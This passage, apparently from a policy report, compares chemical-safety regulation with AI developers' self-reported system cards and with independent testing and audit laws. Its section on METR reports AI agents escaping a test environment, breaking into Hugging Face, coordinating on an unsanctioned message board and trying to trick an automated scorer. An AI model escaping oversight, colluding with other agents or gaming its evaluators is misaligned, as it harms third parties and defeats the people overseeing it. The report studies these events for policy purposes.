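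The EU has so far mostly chosen to check more dossiers. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum share of dossiers checked from 5% to 20%, citing the German study among its reasons. Checking is slow, and by one estimate a full-time ECHA employee can complete five checks a year. In June 2026, ECHA was still reporting problems with data quality and late updates, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

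### Invented data at Industrial Bio-Test

REACH failures are mostly gaps that a careful reader could find, but made-up data are much harder to spot. In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States and did more than a third of the toxicology tests run by such laboratories. Its staff replaced dead rats with live ones without recording it. One laboratory assistant later testified that he had watched Paul Wright, who ran the rat studies, make up body weights to fill gaps in the records.

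Although IBT was an outside laboratory, it wasn't independent of its customers. Wright came to IBT from Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, and later went back. In 1975 IBT drafted a report describing one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change.

In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies and began to investigate. In October 1983 a court in Chicago convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of fraud. By then the US Environmental Protection Agency had registered pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting, as EPA (1983) acknowledged when announcing new rules for laboratories. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* dates the FDA's version of these rules to June 1979.

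These rules, known as Good Laboratory Practice, cover how laboratories manage their animals, document their tests and handle data, and government inspectors visit to check compliance. They make it harder to invent data, but they don't ensure that a company tests the right kind of animal. Earlier studies had linked the fungicide fenamidone to changes in brain weight in one strain of rat, so EPA asked Bayer for a study of brain development in that strain. Bayer submitted one in a different strain, and EPA asked it to repeat part of the work. *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that EPA's inspection programme also needed improvement.

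### Studies that Europe didn't get

A company can also follow every laboratory rule and then not submit the report. *What you don’t know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022), by two researchers at Swedish universities, describes an example involving glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. It reports that a 2001 study sponsored by Syngenta found changes in the activity of young rats exposed to a related form of glyphosate before and after birth. The study was missing from the EU dossier. The European Chemicals Agency later said it couldn't tell whether the chemical or an impurity had caused the changes, but Mie and Rudén reply that the supposed impurity was apparently water.

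They then looked for other missing studies of whether a pesticide harms the developing brain, by searching the matching EU dossiers for studies that companies had given to EPA. Of 35 studies, 9 (26%) were missing from the most recent dossier, and the researchers found no justification for any of the omissions. Bayer had sponsored three of the nine and Syngenta another three.

Three of the nine missing studies affected regulators' decisions once regulators had them. A study of the insecticide abamectin led EFSA to lower the exposure it considers safe, which will restrict or end some uses, such as on apples. Another study contributed to the EU's refusal to renew approval of the insecticide ethoprophos, and a third contributed to a hazard classification for pymetrozine. Four others could affect safety limits or classifications. One made no difference, and too little is known about the last to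 tell whether it did. In five of the nine cases, EFSA learned of the study from Mie and Rudén.

Not every omission was deliberate concealment. Sometimes a different company had paid for the study, and the one applying for renewal may not have known about it. EU reviewers had also seen at least a summary of the ethoprophos study in 2005. They noted no effects on the behaviour of young rats, although a review for the EPA a few months earlier had found effects at every dose. Still, the 2016 renewal dossier left out this study while including seven others on reproduction and development.

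The 26% also doesn't measure how many studies companies withhold altogether, because the method can't detect a study that a company kept from both EPA and the EU. Companies may also leave out studies of brain development more often than other studies, because the EU doesn't always require them.

When regulators had the full reports, they also often disagreed with the laboratory's conclusions. For six of the studies, Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's and the regulators' figures for the highest dose that was harmless to the young rats. The regulators chose a lower dose in four cases. In one they chose the same dose but identified a more serious effect above it, and in one they agreed with the laboratory. Six studies is a small sample, but the results are a good argument for giving officials the test data behind a system card as well as the developer's conclusions.

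### What DuPont knew about PFOA

Some companies have withheld evidence of harm from every regulator. DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that persists in the body for years, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1981 the company had evidence that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. By 1991 it knew that PFOA had reached a public water supply near the plant at levels above the company's own guideline.

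American law required companies to tell EPA promptly about information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but DuPont didn't report these findings. EPA learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while representing a farmer whose cattle were dying. EPA brought a case in 2004, and DuPont settled the next year for $16.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement included a $10.25 million civil penalty, which EPA called the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. A separate settlement with local residents paid for a panel of independent scientists, which in 2011 and 2012 found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

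The reporting rule let DuPont judge first whether its findings were serious enough to report. AI developers make similar judgements under SB 53, and if they leave something out, California may learn of it only through a lawsuit or a whistleblower, as EPA did.

Larger fines might have changed DuPont's calculation. Mie and Rudén note that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million in 2012 for not giving the FDA certain safety data on a diabetes drug. They know of no penalty for a pesticide company that withheld older studies from the EU.

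### Copied pages in the glyphosate assessment

A regulator that has the whole dossier may still adopt the company's account of it. Germany led the assessment when glyphosate came up for renewal in the EU, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the health section of the assessment report. *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste* (Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, 2019) compared that section with the manufacturers' dossier. Members of the European Parliament commissioned the comparison, and Burtscher-Schaden worked for Global 2000, an environmental group that opposes glyphosate.

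They classed 50.1% of the text in the chapters on published health studies as plagiarism, and found none in the other chapters, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Plagiarism allegation likely to spur activist challenges of EU approval* (2019). They accused BfR of deliberately pretending to have made an independent assessment. GUE/NGL, one of the parliamentary groups behind the study, wrongly applied the 50.1% figure to the whole safety assessment in its press release, *Study*.

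BfR replied in *Unfounded allegations against scientific assessment authorities* that it is "customary and recognised" for authorities to include passages from company documents after critically evaluating the original studies. According to Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent* (2019), it rejected any accusation of deliberate deception and pointed out that the report was a draft that had gone through several reviews. In *Open letter from Maria Noichl, Member of the European Parliament, to BfR* (2019), Noichl objected to the institute's response.

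BfR's defence is reasonable for neutral descriptions of how a laboratory ran a test, since rewriting them would add nothing. It is weaker for the chapters on published studies, where a regulator is most likely to find evidence that the manufacturer didn't pay for. If BfR used the manufacturers' summaries of these studies, readers couldn't easily tell which judgements were its own. The copying doesn't show that BfR failed to read the originals, though. To test that, someone would have to check how often BfR disagreed with the manufacturers about which studies were reliable.

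In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". EFSA concluded later that year that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The copied pages may not explain this disagreement, because BfR says it based its position on cancer mainly on an addendum, for which it re-examined the original studies after IARC's decision. However, BfR had already reached its conclusion before this review, which it completed in August 2015, within about a month of IARC publishing its full reasoning.

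IARC and EFSA also used different evidence. IARC considered only publicly available studies, including some of commercial weedkillers that contain other ingredients. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself and relied heavily on unpublished company studies. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. In 2016 a separate panel run jointly by the WHO and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer. So the copying clearly shows that company text reached an official document, but it is poor evidence that the text changed the verdict on cancer.

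### A ghost-written paper in government documents

Another glyphosate paper comes closer to showing directly how far a company's account can spread. In 2000 a scientific journal published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. It concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017, lawsuits by people with cancer revealed Monsanto's internal emails. In one, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), an employee suggested that Monsanto write a new paper and said outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 paper this way.

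Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, found that the paper ranked in the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations. WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026) reports that hundreds of academic papers and dozens of government documents had cited it without a caveat. The Canadian Forest Service, among others, cited it as evidence of safety, according to TerraDaily. *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Kaurov and Oreskes, 2025) reports that some public health agencies kept citing it without a warning after 2017.

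They were studying ghostwriting and hadn't picked the paper as the worst case in toxicology. Kaurov told AgFunderNews that "this was just a random paper" (*Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*). After publishing their analysis, they asked the journal to retract the paper, and it did so in late 2025, eight years after the emails became public. The journal's editor cited doubts about the authors' independence and about the integrity of the cancer studies they had presented, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

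Monsanto told Space Daily that its involvement in the retracted glyphosate paper "did not rise to the level of authorship", and the paper's acknowledgements disclosed it. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, the toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) also defend the paper and argue that the journal should reverse the retraction.

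The citation counts measure how far the paper spread, but not how many decisions it changed. An official might have cited it after reaching the same view from other evidence. BfR's review of glyphosate covered more than 300 studies and 900 other publications, so removing this paper might have made no difference. The paper probably had more influence in places such as forestry departments, which cite toxicology but don't assess it themselves.

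A system card has the developer's name on it, so officials know whose claims to be sceptical of. But people who repeat those claims in later documents may leave the name out. Someone who cites Senator Warren's letter about Claude Mythos, for example, may not realise that much of its content came from Anthropic. Researchers could trace claims from system cards through government documents and count how often officials name the developer as the source.

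### Europe's list of studies

The controversy over glyphosate helped produce the EU's main reform, a transparency regulation. In 2017, more than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban on the weedkiller and for regulators to stop relying on studies chosen by manufacturers. The EU adopted the regulation in 2019, and it took effect in March 2021. It covers pesticides and other products that EFSA assesses, such as food additives, but does not apply to REACH.

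It made three main changes for pesticides:

- **Notification.** A company must notify EFSA of a study before it starts, and so must the laboratory if it is in the EU. EFSA can then compare the list with the dossier. If a company leaves out a notified study, or submits one it never notified, without a good reason, EFSA can treat the application as invalid and delay it.
- **Publication.** EFSA publishes the dossier early in the process, apart from confidential passages, and asks whether anyone knows of other relevant studies. Outsiders no longer have to wait for a lawsuit or a freedom-of-information request to see most of the evidence.
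- **Public studies.** In exceptional cases, such as a serious scientific controversy, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study to verify disputed evidence. The EU pays for it.

Mie and Rudén expect notification to stop companies from hiding new studies if officials enforce it strictly. There is little evidence yet on whether it has. Nobody seems to have repeated their count for studies begun since March 2021, and it would take several years for enough of these studies to reach a dossier.

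Most of the evidence that officials use is also older than the reform. When Mie and Rudén wrote, the EU allowed 318 conventional pesticide ingredients, only four of which it had first approved in the previous five years. Companies renewing an older ingredient usually resubmit existing studies, which the duty to notify doesn't cover. Mie and Rudén suggest finding missing studies by exchanging lists with EPA and by using the lists that laboratories show to inspectors under the rules that followed the IBT scandal. They also want public authorities to commission all new safety studies and charge the manufacturers for them, because notification doesn't stop a company from choosing a strain of rat that is likely to give favorable results.

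AI developers could adopt notification more quickly than chemical companies, because they replace their models within months and would soon have few unlisted tests left. But a developer can run a test on a model thousands of times during training, whereas companies run few studies of brain development in rats because these are slow and expensive. Listing every run would give officials more entries than they could review. A workable rule might cover only the tests that a developer plans to use in deciding whether to release a model, and require the developer to report all of their results.

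## Whether self-reporting displaces independent assessment

A list of planned tests would help officials notice what a developer has left out, but they would still be reading the developer's results. To get independent results, they have to test the model themselves or find someone else who will. Critics worry that self-reporting will crowd out this independent testing. An official who receives a 244-page system card may assume that someone has already done the testing, or may have no staff time left for it after reading the card.

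### Making the claim testable

A government that does very little testing is poor evidence that self-reporting displaces independent assessment, because it might have done just as little if system cards had never existed. A better test is whether governments fund, demand or use less outside testing where developers' reports are fuller. The rival claim is that alarming reports push governments to build their own testing. That claim would be false if officials responded to such reports only with meetings and statements.

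Both claims could be partly true, since a frightening card might prompt independent tests while a reassuring one discourages them. The card for Claude Mythos was frightening, so the events of 2026 are better evidence on whether cards prompt tests than on whether they crowd them out.

Comparing countries also doesn't show whether self-reporting displaces independent assessment. Officials in London, Berlin and Brussels could all download the same card for Mythos, so the card can't explain why some governments tested the model and others didn't. A more useful comparison is between developers, or between the months before and after the Mythos announcement.

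The US government's testing agreements suggest that self-reporting does not displace independent assessment. The government made its first agreements in 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish some of the longest system cards. It announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If full reports made testing seem unnecessary, officials would have had more reason to start with xAI, which did very poorly on the Stanford-led transparency index. But companies that are comfortable with disclosure may also be more willing to accept testers, so the system cards may not have caused the agreements.

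The timing supports the rival claim. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the new agreements came about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The companies agreed to provide versions with few or no guardrails. In the same week, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments. The administration had dismissed such measures for more than a year.

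The best evidence that self-reporting displaces independent assessment comes from California, where legislators kept SB 53's duty to publish but dropped its yearly outside audits. Any displacement there was brief, because in August 2026 the same legislature passed SB 813, under which the state would certify organisations to test frontier models (California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

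### One card, unequal access

Governments' access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 varied enormously.

| Body | Contact with Mythos Preview | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tested it by mid-April and published the results | £100 million in public funding, over 100 technical staff |
| US testing centre (CAISI) | Had a testing agreement with Anthropic, but no public results are known | $10 million a year |
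| Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI) | Talks in April, no access | – |
| EU AI Office | Talks, but no access by early May | Over 125 staff, not all working on safety |
| EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | Due to get access in June | – |

Most of the European details come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which draws on Politico's interviews with officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's agency confirmed it was talking to Anthropic. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given her agency meaningful insight into how the model worked. But that insight came from the developer, and the agency had no way to check it.

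The EU's AI Office was in a similar position. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament on May 6 that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities, although the Office had no access to the model (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The analysis must have relied largely on other people's accounts, probably Anthropic's and the British institute's. The Office used a self-report in place of a test only because it couldn't run one.

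The Office also wanted access to Mythos, and a Commission spokesman said it would obtain this if needed once its enforcement powers began in August. This is hard to reconcile with the crowding-out hypothesis that officials who have read a detailed report will lose interest in testing.

Rules don't explain the gap between Britain and the rest of Europe, since Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice and British testing was entirely voluntary. One researcher who helped draft the AI Act told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't put the model on the market, which is when the Act's main obligations begin. The Decoder attributes the gap more to expertise. The British institute can pay above normal government rates and has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Office still had unfilled leadership posts the previous autumn, and it hired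 so slowly that candidates accepted other jobs.

Expertise helps an agency get access to models because good testers are useful to the developer, for example when they warn it about a flaw its own staff missed. Weaker agencies can't get models because they lack skilled testers, and without models to work on, they will struggle to recruit any.

Developers could also offer access for their own reasons. In May, while EU officials were complaining about Anthropic, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cybersecurity model. The offer made Anthropic look uncooperative, though OpenAI may well have also wanted to help Europe defend itself. A regulator that depends on such offers will tend to test the models that companies want it to see.

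Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA would get access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. Using a model to look for flaws in one's own systems can reveal a lot about its abilities, but it is narrower than assessing the model's dangers, and Anthropic set the terms. Less than two weeks later, the Fable suspension cut ENISA off from Anthropic's newer models.

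### Whether alarm built anything

The rival claim explains the demand for testing well, but testing capacity less well. The British government founded its institute, the strongest public tester in the comparison, in 2023, long before Mythos. Alarm in April 2026 gave the institute an important model to test.

The American centre had reported more than 40 evaluations by mid-2026, while The Decoder counted at least 16 models tested by the British institute in April. The figures aren't comparable because a tester can evaluate one model several times. The quality of the American evaluations is also hard to judge because most of the results aren't public.

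The US centre for AI safety's resources have not kept pace with official concern. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, found that the centre was still allocated $10 million a year in November, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

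The administration's dislike of AI regulation predates Mythos and its card, and seems a likelier explanation for the centre's small budget than satisfaction with what developers had written. OpenAI, which might be expected to welcome a weak tester, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Self-reporting may still be partly to blame, because a government that trusts companies to police themselves has less reason to pay for its own testers. In September, after several AI agents had escaped their makers' control, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

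### Government tests that nobody can read

A government tester that the developer doesn't control can still answer to politicians who want a particular result. US government testing has become more exposed to this problem during 2026.

The executive order of June 2 called for a way to test new models' hacking abilities. Officials completed a voluntary framework by their August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The framework covers only "closed" models, which the developer keeps on its own computers (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026), so it excludes models that anyone can download.

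The White House still hadn't published the framework by September 10, CBS News reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for related records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

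Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on leaked test questions and a detailed account of a successful attack would help criminals. Neither reason justifies hiding basic rules, such as which models the government tests and what happens if one does badly. The British institute has shown that a tester can publish useful results without describing how to carry out an attack.

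The testing centre has also stopped publishing its own findings, some of which it used to make public, including a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its competitors. By June its ability to share results was in doubt, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped.

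In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but their sources differ, and both describe efforts to have the centre's officials report to the White House.

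Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The opposite bias is also possible, because this administration has fought publicly with Anthropic and might welcome bad results about its models. Others argue that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right, but without published results, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the centre had gained influence or was just obeying the White House.

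When governments keep their test results secret, developers also regain some control over what the public learns. When CAISI tested the repaired safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June, the public learned of its favourable verdict from Anthropic. If the government tests a model and publishes nothing, the developer's document may remain the only public account, with added authority from a test whose results the public cannot read.

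### Britain's tests and American permission

The British institute publishes results that are unfavourable to AI developers. In July it ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated company networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the tests. Mythos 5, tested without its safety filters, targeted real software developers (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

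Five weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That request, which came from Cairncross's office, explains the missed tests better than a link to the event five weeks earlier.

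A senior official defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, around the time of the Mythos 5.1 dispute, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the companies applied it differently. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times republished as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

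Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 episode by saying that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could help with models that companies want to sell there, but it would have been less useful for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to American organisations. British law couldn't easily force a company to share such a model if the US government forbade it.

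The White House has also reportedly taken over decisions about which organisations get early access to the most powerful models, though it calls participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A foreign agency may now need the consent of both the developer and the US government to get a model.

### METR at OpenAI

Private evaluators face the same problem with access, and METR has described its own case in unusual detail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate part of the incident, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

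Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR's investigation added something that a self-report might not have. METR found that the agents already had a way to generate the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. News reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR also agreed to examine what instructions the agents had received. OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, left out the specific prompt, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

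OpenAI's report contained damaging admissions, including that the company didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. Both documents were still needed.

The terms were restrictive, however:

- **Scope.** METR could answer seven agreed questions, mostly about events from July 7 to July 13. It couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.
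- **Access.** METR couldn't run the internal model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
- **Publication.** METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the arrangement. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it.

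METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse OpenAI's transcripts. It is funded by donations (METR), and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months (METR). The credits were worth less than 1% of that, so they have probably attracted more attention than they deserve.

METR's use of the credits is more worrying. Even if all three investigators had read for ten hours a day for all six days, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but wasn't confident that it would have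 noticed.

METR writes in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it was "consciously aware" that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. This is probably true, since few evaluators would volunteer it. A ban on payments can't remove this pressure, because even an evaluator with $71 million would have nothing to investigate if developers stopped inviting it in.

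The history of chemical testing casts doubt on one reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* that such a report "would not have been called independent in any other industry". Industrial Bio-Test was nominally an outside laboratory, yet it changed a conclusion about cancer at a Monsanto manager's request. METR was in a considerably better position, because it could tell readers about its restrictions and OpenAI had no power to rewrite its findings. Another commenter pointed out that a limited outside report is much better than the company's account alone.

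METR also got more access by asking for it. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided the larger set. OpenAI deserves credit for expanding METR's access, which it could have refused to do.

### Who controls the outside result

Publication terms vary even for the same evaluator. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control (METR).

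| | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Donors, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Donors, with free access and credits from companies | Four developers | METR, except for non-public evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Developers, with US objections for a time | The institute, which has published unfavourable results |
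| US testing centre | American taxpayers | Developers, by voluntary agreement | The US government, which has stopped publishing |

None of the four can insist on access, and even a publicly funded tester that has the model may be unable to publish.

Officials often learn about outside results from the developer's own card, which lets the developer choose what to emphasise. A developer could invite five groups and give the most space to the two with the most reassuring findings. Even if each summary were accurate, readers would get too favourable a picture. Summaries can also contain mistakes, like the one Anthropic corrected in the Mythos Preview card, and these are harder to spot when the outside group has no report of its own.

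When outside testers publish their own results, as the British institute did for Mythos Preview, officials largely avoid having to rely on the developer's account of them. If a tester publishes nothing, officials should treat the card's summary of its results as part of the developer's self-report. It would also help if cards listed every outside group that tested the model, including those whose results the developer chose not to discuss.

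### Displacement or dependence

Displacement and dependence differ in what officials would do if a developer gave them full access to a model. Under displacement, they would do little with that access because they already thought the developer's report was good enough, whereas under dependence they would start testing. ENISA and the AI Office had both been seeking access to Mythos, and the British institute has tested nearly every major model that companies have given it access to, so the problem in Europe was clearly dependence.

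The American case is less clear. Officials there had access and used it, then stopped publishing. For the public, that is a failure of independent assessment, but there is little sign that long system cards caused it.

Overall, the comparison favours the view that self-reporting leads governments to seek independent assessment, at least for hacking. Anthropic's alarming account of Mythos was followed by new testing agreements, a federal testing framework and EU pressure for access. But governments mostly asked for more testing without building much more capacity to do it.

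Self-reporting could still crowd out independent assessment where a developer's reassuring claims discourage governments from testing a risk. The American framework covers hacking, but there was no comparable rush to test the risk from chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's Mythos card rated low. The US centre does cover these weapons in its broader programme, so officials haven't ignored them. Any such effect would be easy to miss, because a risk that a company calls low is unlikely to prompt urgent meetings. Researchers could look for it by recording how developers rated each risk in past cards and whether any government tested that risk within the following six months.

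If full reports displaced testing, governments would have a reason to rely on them less or ask for shorter ones. But a shorter report wouldn't have helped Germany's cybersecurity agency in April, which needed access to the model and people who knew how to test it.

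## Laws that require outside evaluation

In April 2026, an agency could test Claude Mythos only if Anthropic agreed. Since then, governments in the United States and Europe have adopted, started to enforce or proposed measures that make outside checks depend less on the developer's consent. They differ mainly in what outside evaluators can examine and whether a bad result can stop a release.

### Illinois's yearly audit

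Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Skadden, write that Illinois was the first state to make large developers hire an outsider every year to audit their compliance. They note that California and New York already required these developers to publish safety information.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, uses much the same definitions as California's SB 53. From January 1, 2028, the auditor checks whether a large developer has met the requirements of the law's main section. These requirements cover the developer's safety framework, the report it publishes with each new model, and its summaries for the state about risks from internal use. The section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

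The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

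The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and list any conflicts of interest among its staff. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state's copy is also redacted, so Illinois officials may know less than the auditor they rely on.

A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, so an auditor who finds such a failure gives the state's attorney general a reason to sue. A critical audit isn't an offence in itself. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that must hire an auditor, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

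### California's optional verifiers

California passed two laws on September 9, 2026, that regulate the people who check AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must take steps to select and regulate these bodies by January 1, 2028, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

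Neither law requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. SB 813 gives duties to the agency and the verification bodies, which must report to the legislature every year, but verification is voluntary for developers.

An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this protection, and later dropped a seven-member commission that would have written safety standards. Developers might still hire a verifier to reassure customers or insurers, but these incentives are weaker, especially for a company that expects a bad result.

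*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as amended in June, shows that developers' documents also influence debates about how to check developers. The committee quotes Anthropic at length to explain what good outside evaluation would look like. In 2024 the company expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought it wasn't yet obvious which tests would work. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a power to block or reverse releases that fail.

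Anthropic's proposal is stricter than Illinois's law in some ways. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. In a published review, the evaluator would say whether it disagrees with the company's main conclusions and whether the redactions were appropriate. A legislator who copied this proposal would be following a developer's advice, but would require a more thorough audit than Illinois does.

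### What the EU can demand

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice choose their own outside evaluators. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators test the model itself, which Illinois's law does not explicitly require.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has three main powers, which the AI Office uses on its behalf:

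- **Article 91** lets it demand documents and other information from the developer.
- **Article 92** lets it evaluate the model when that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
- **Article 93** lets it require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

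A company that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so refusing is much riskier than breaking Illinois's law. The company doesn't help choose the Office's experts or pay them.

But an evaluation under Article 92 happens only if the Office decides that a model needs one and finds people who can do it. These powers apply only to models on the EU market, so they may be of little use for a model that a company gives only to selected American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

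### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law required outside evaluation, but Congress had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

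| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
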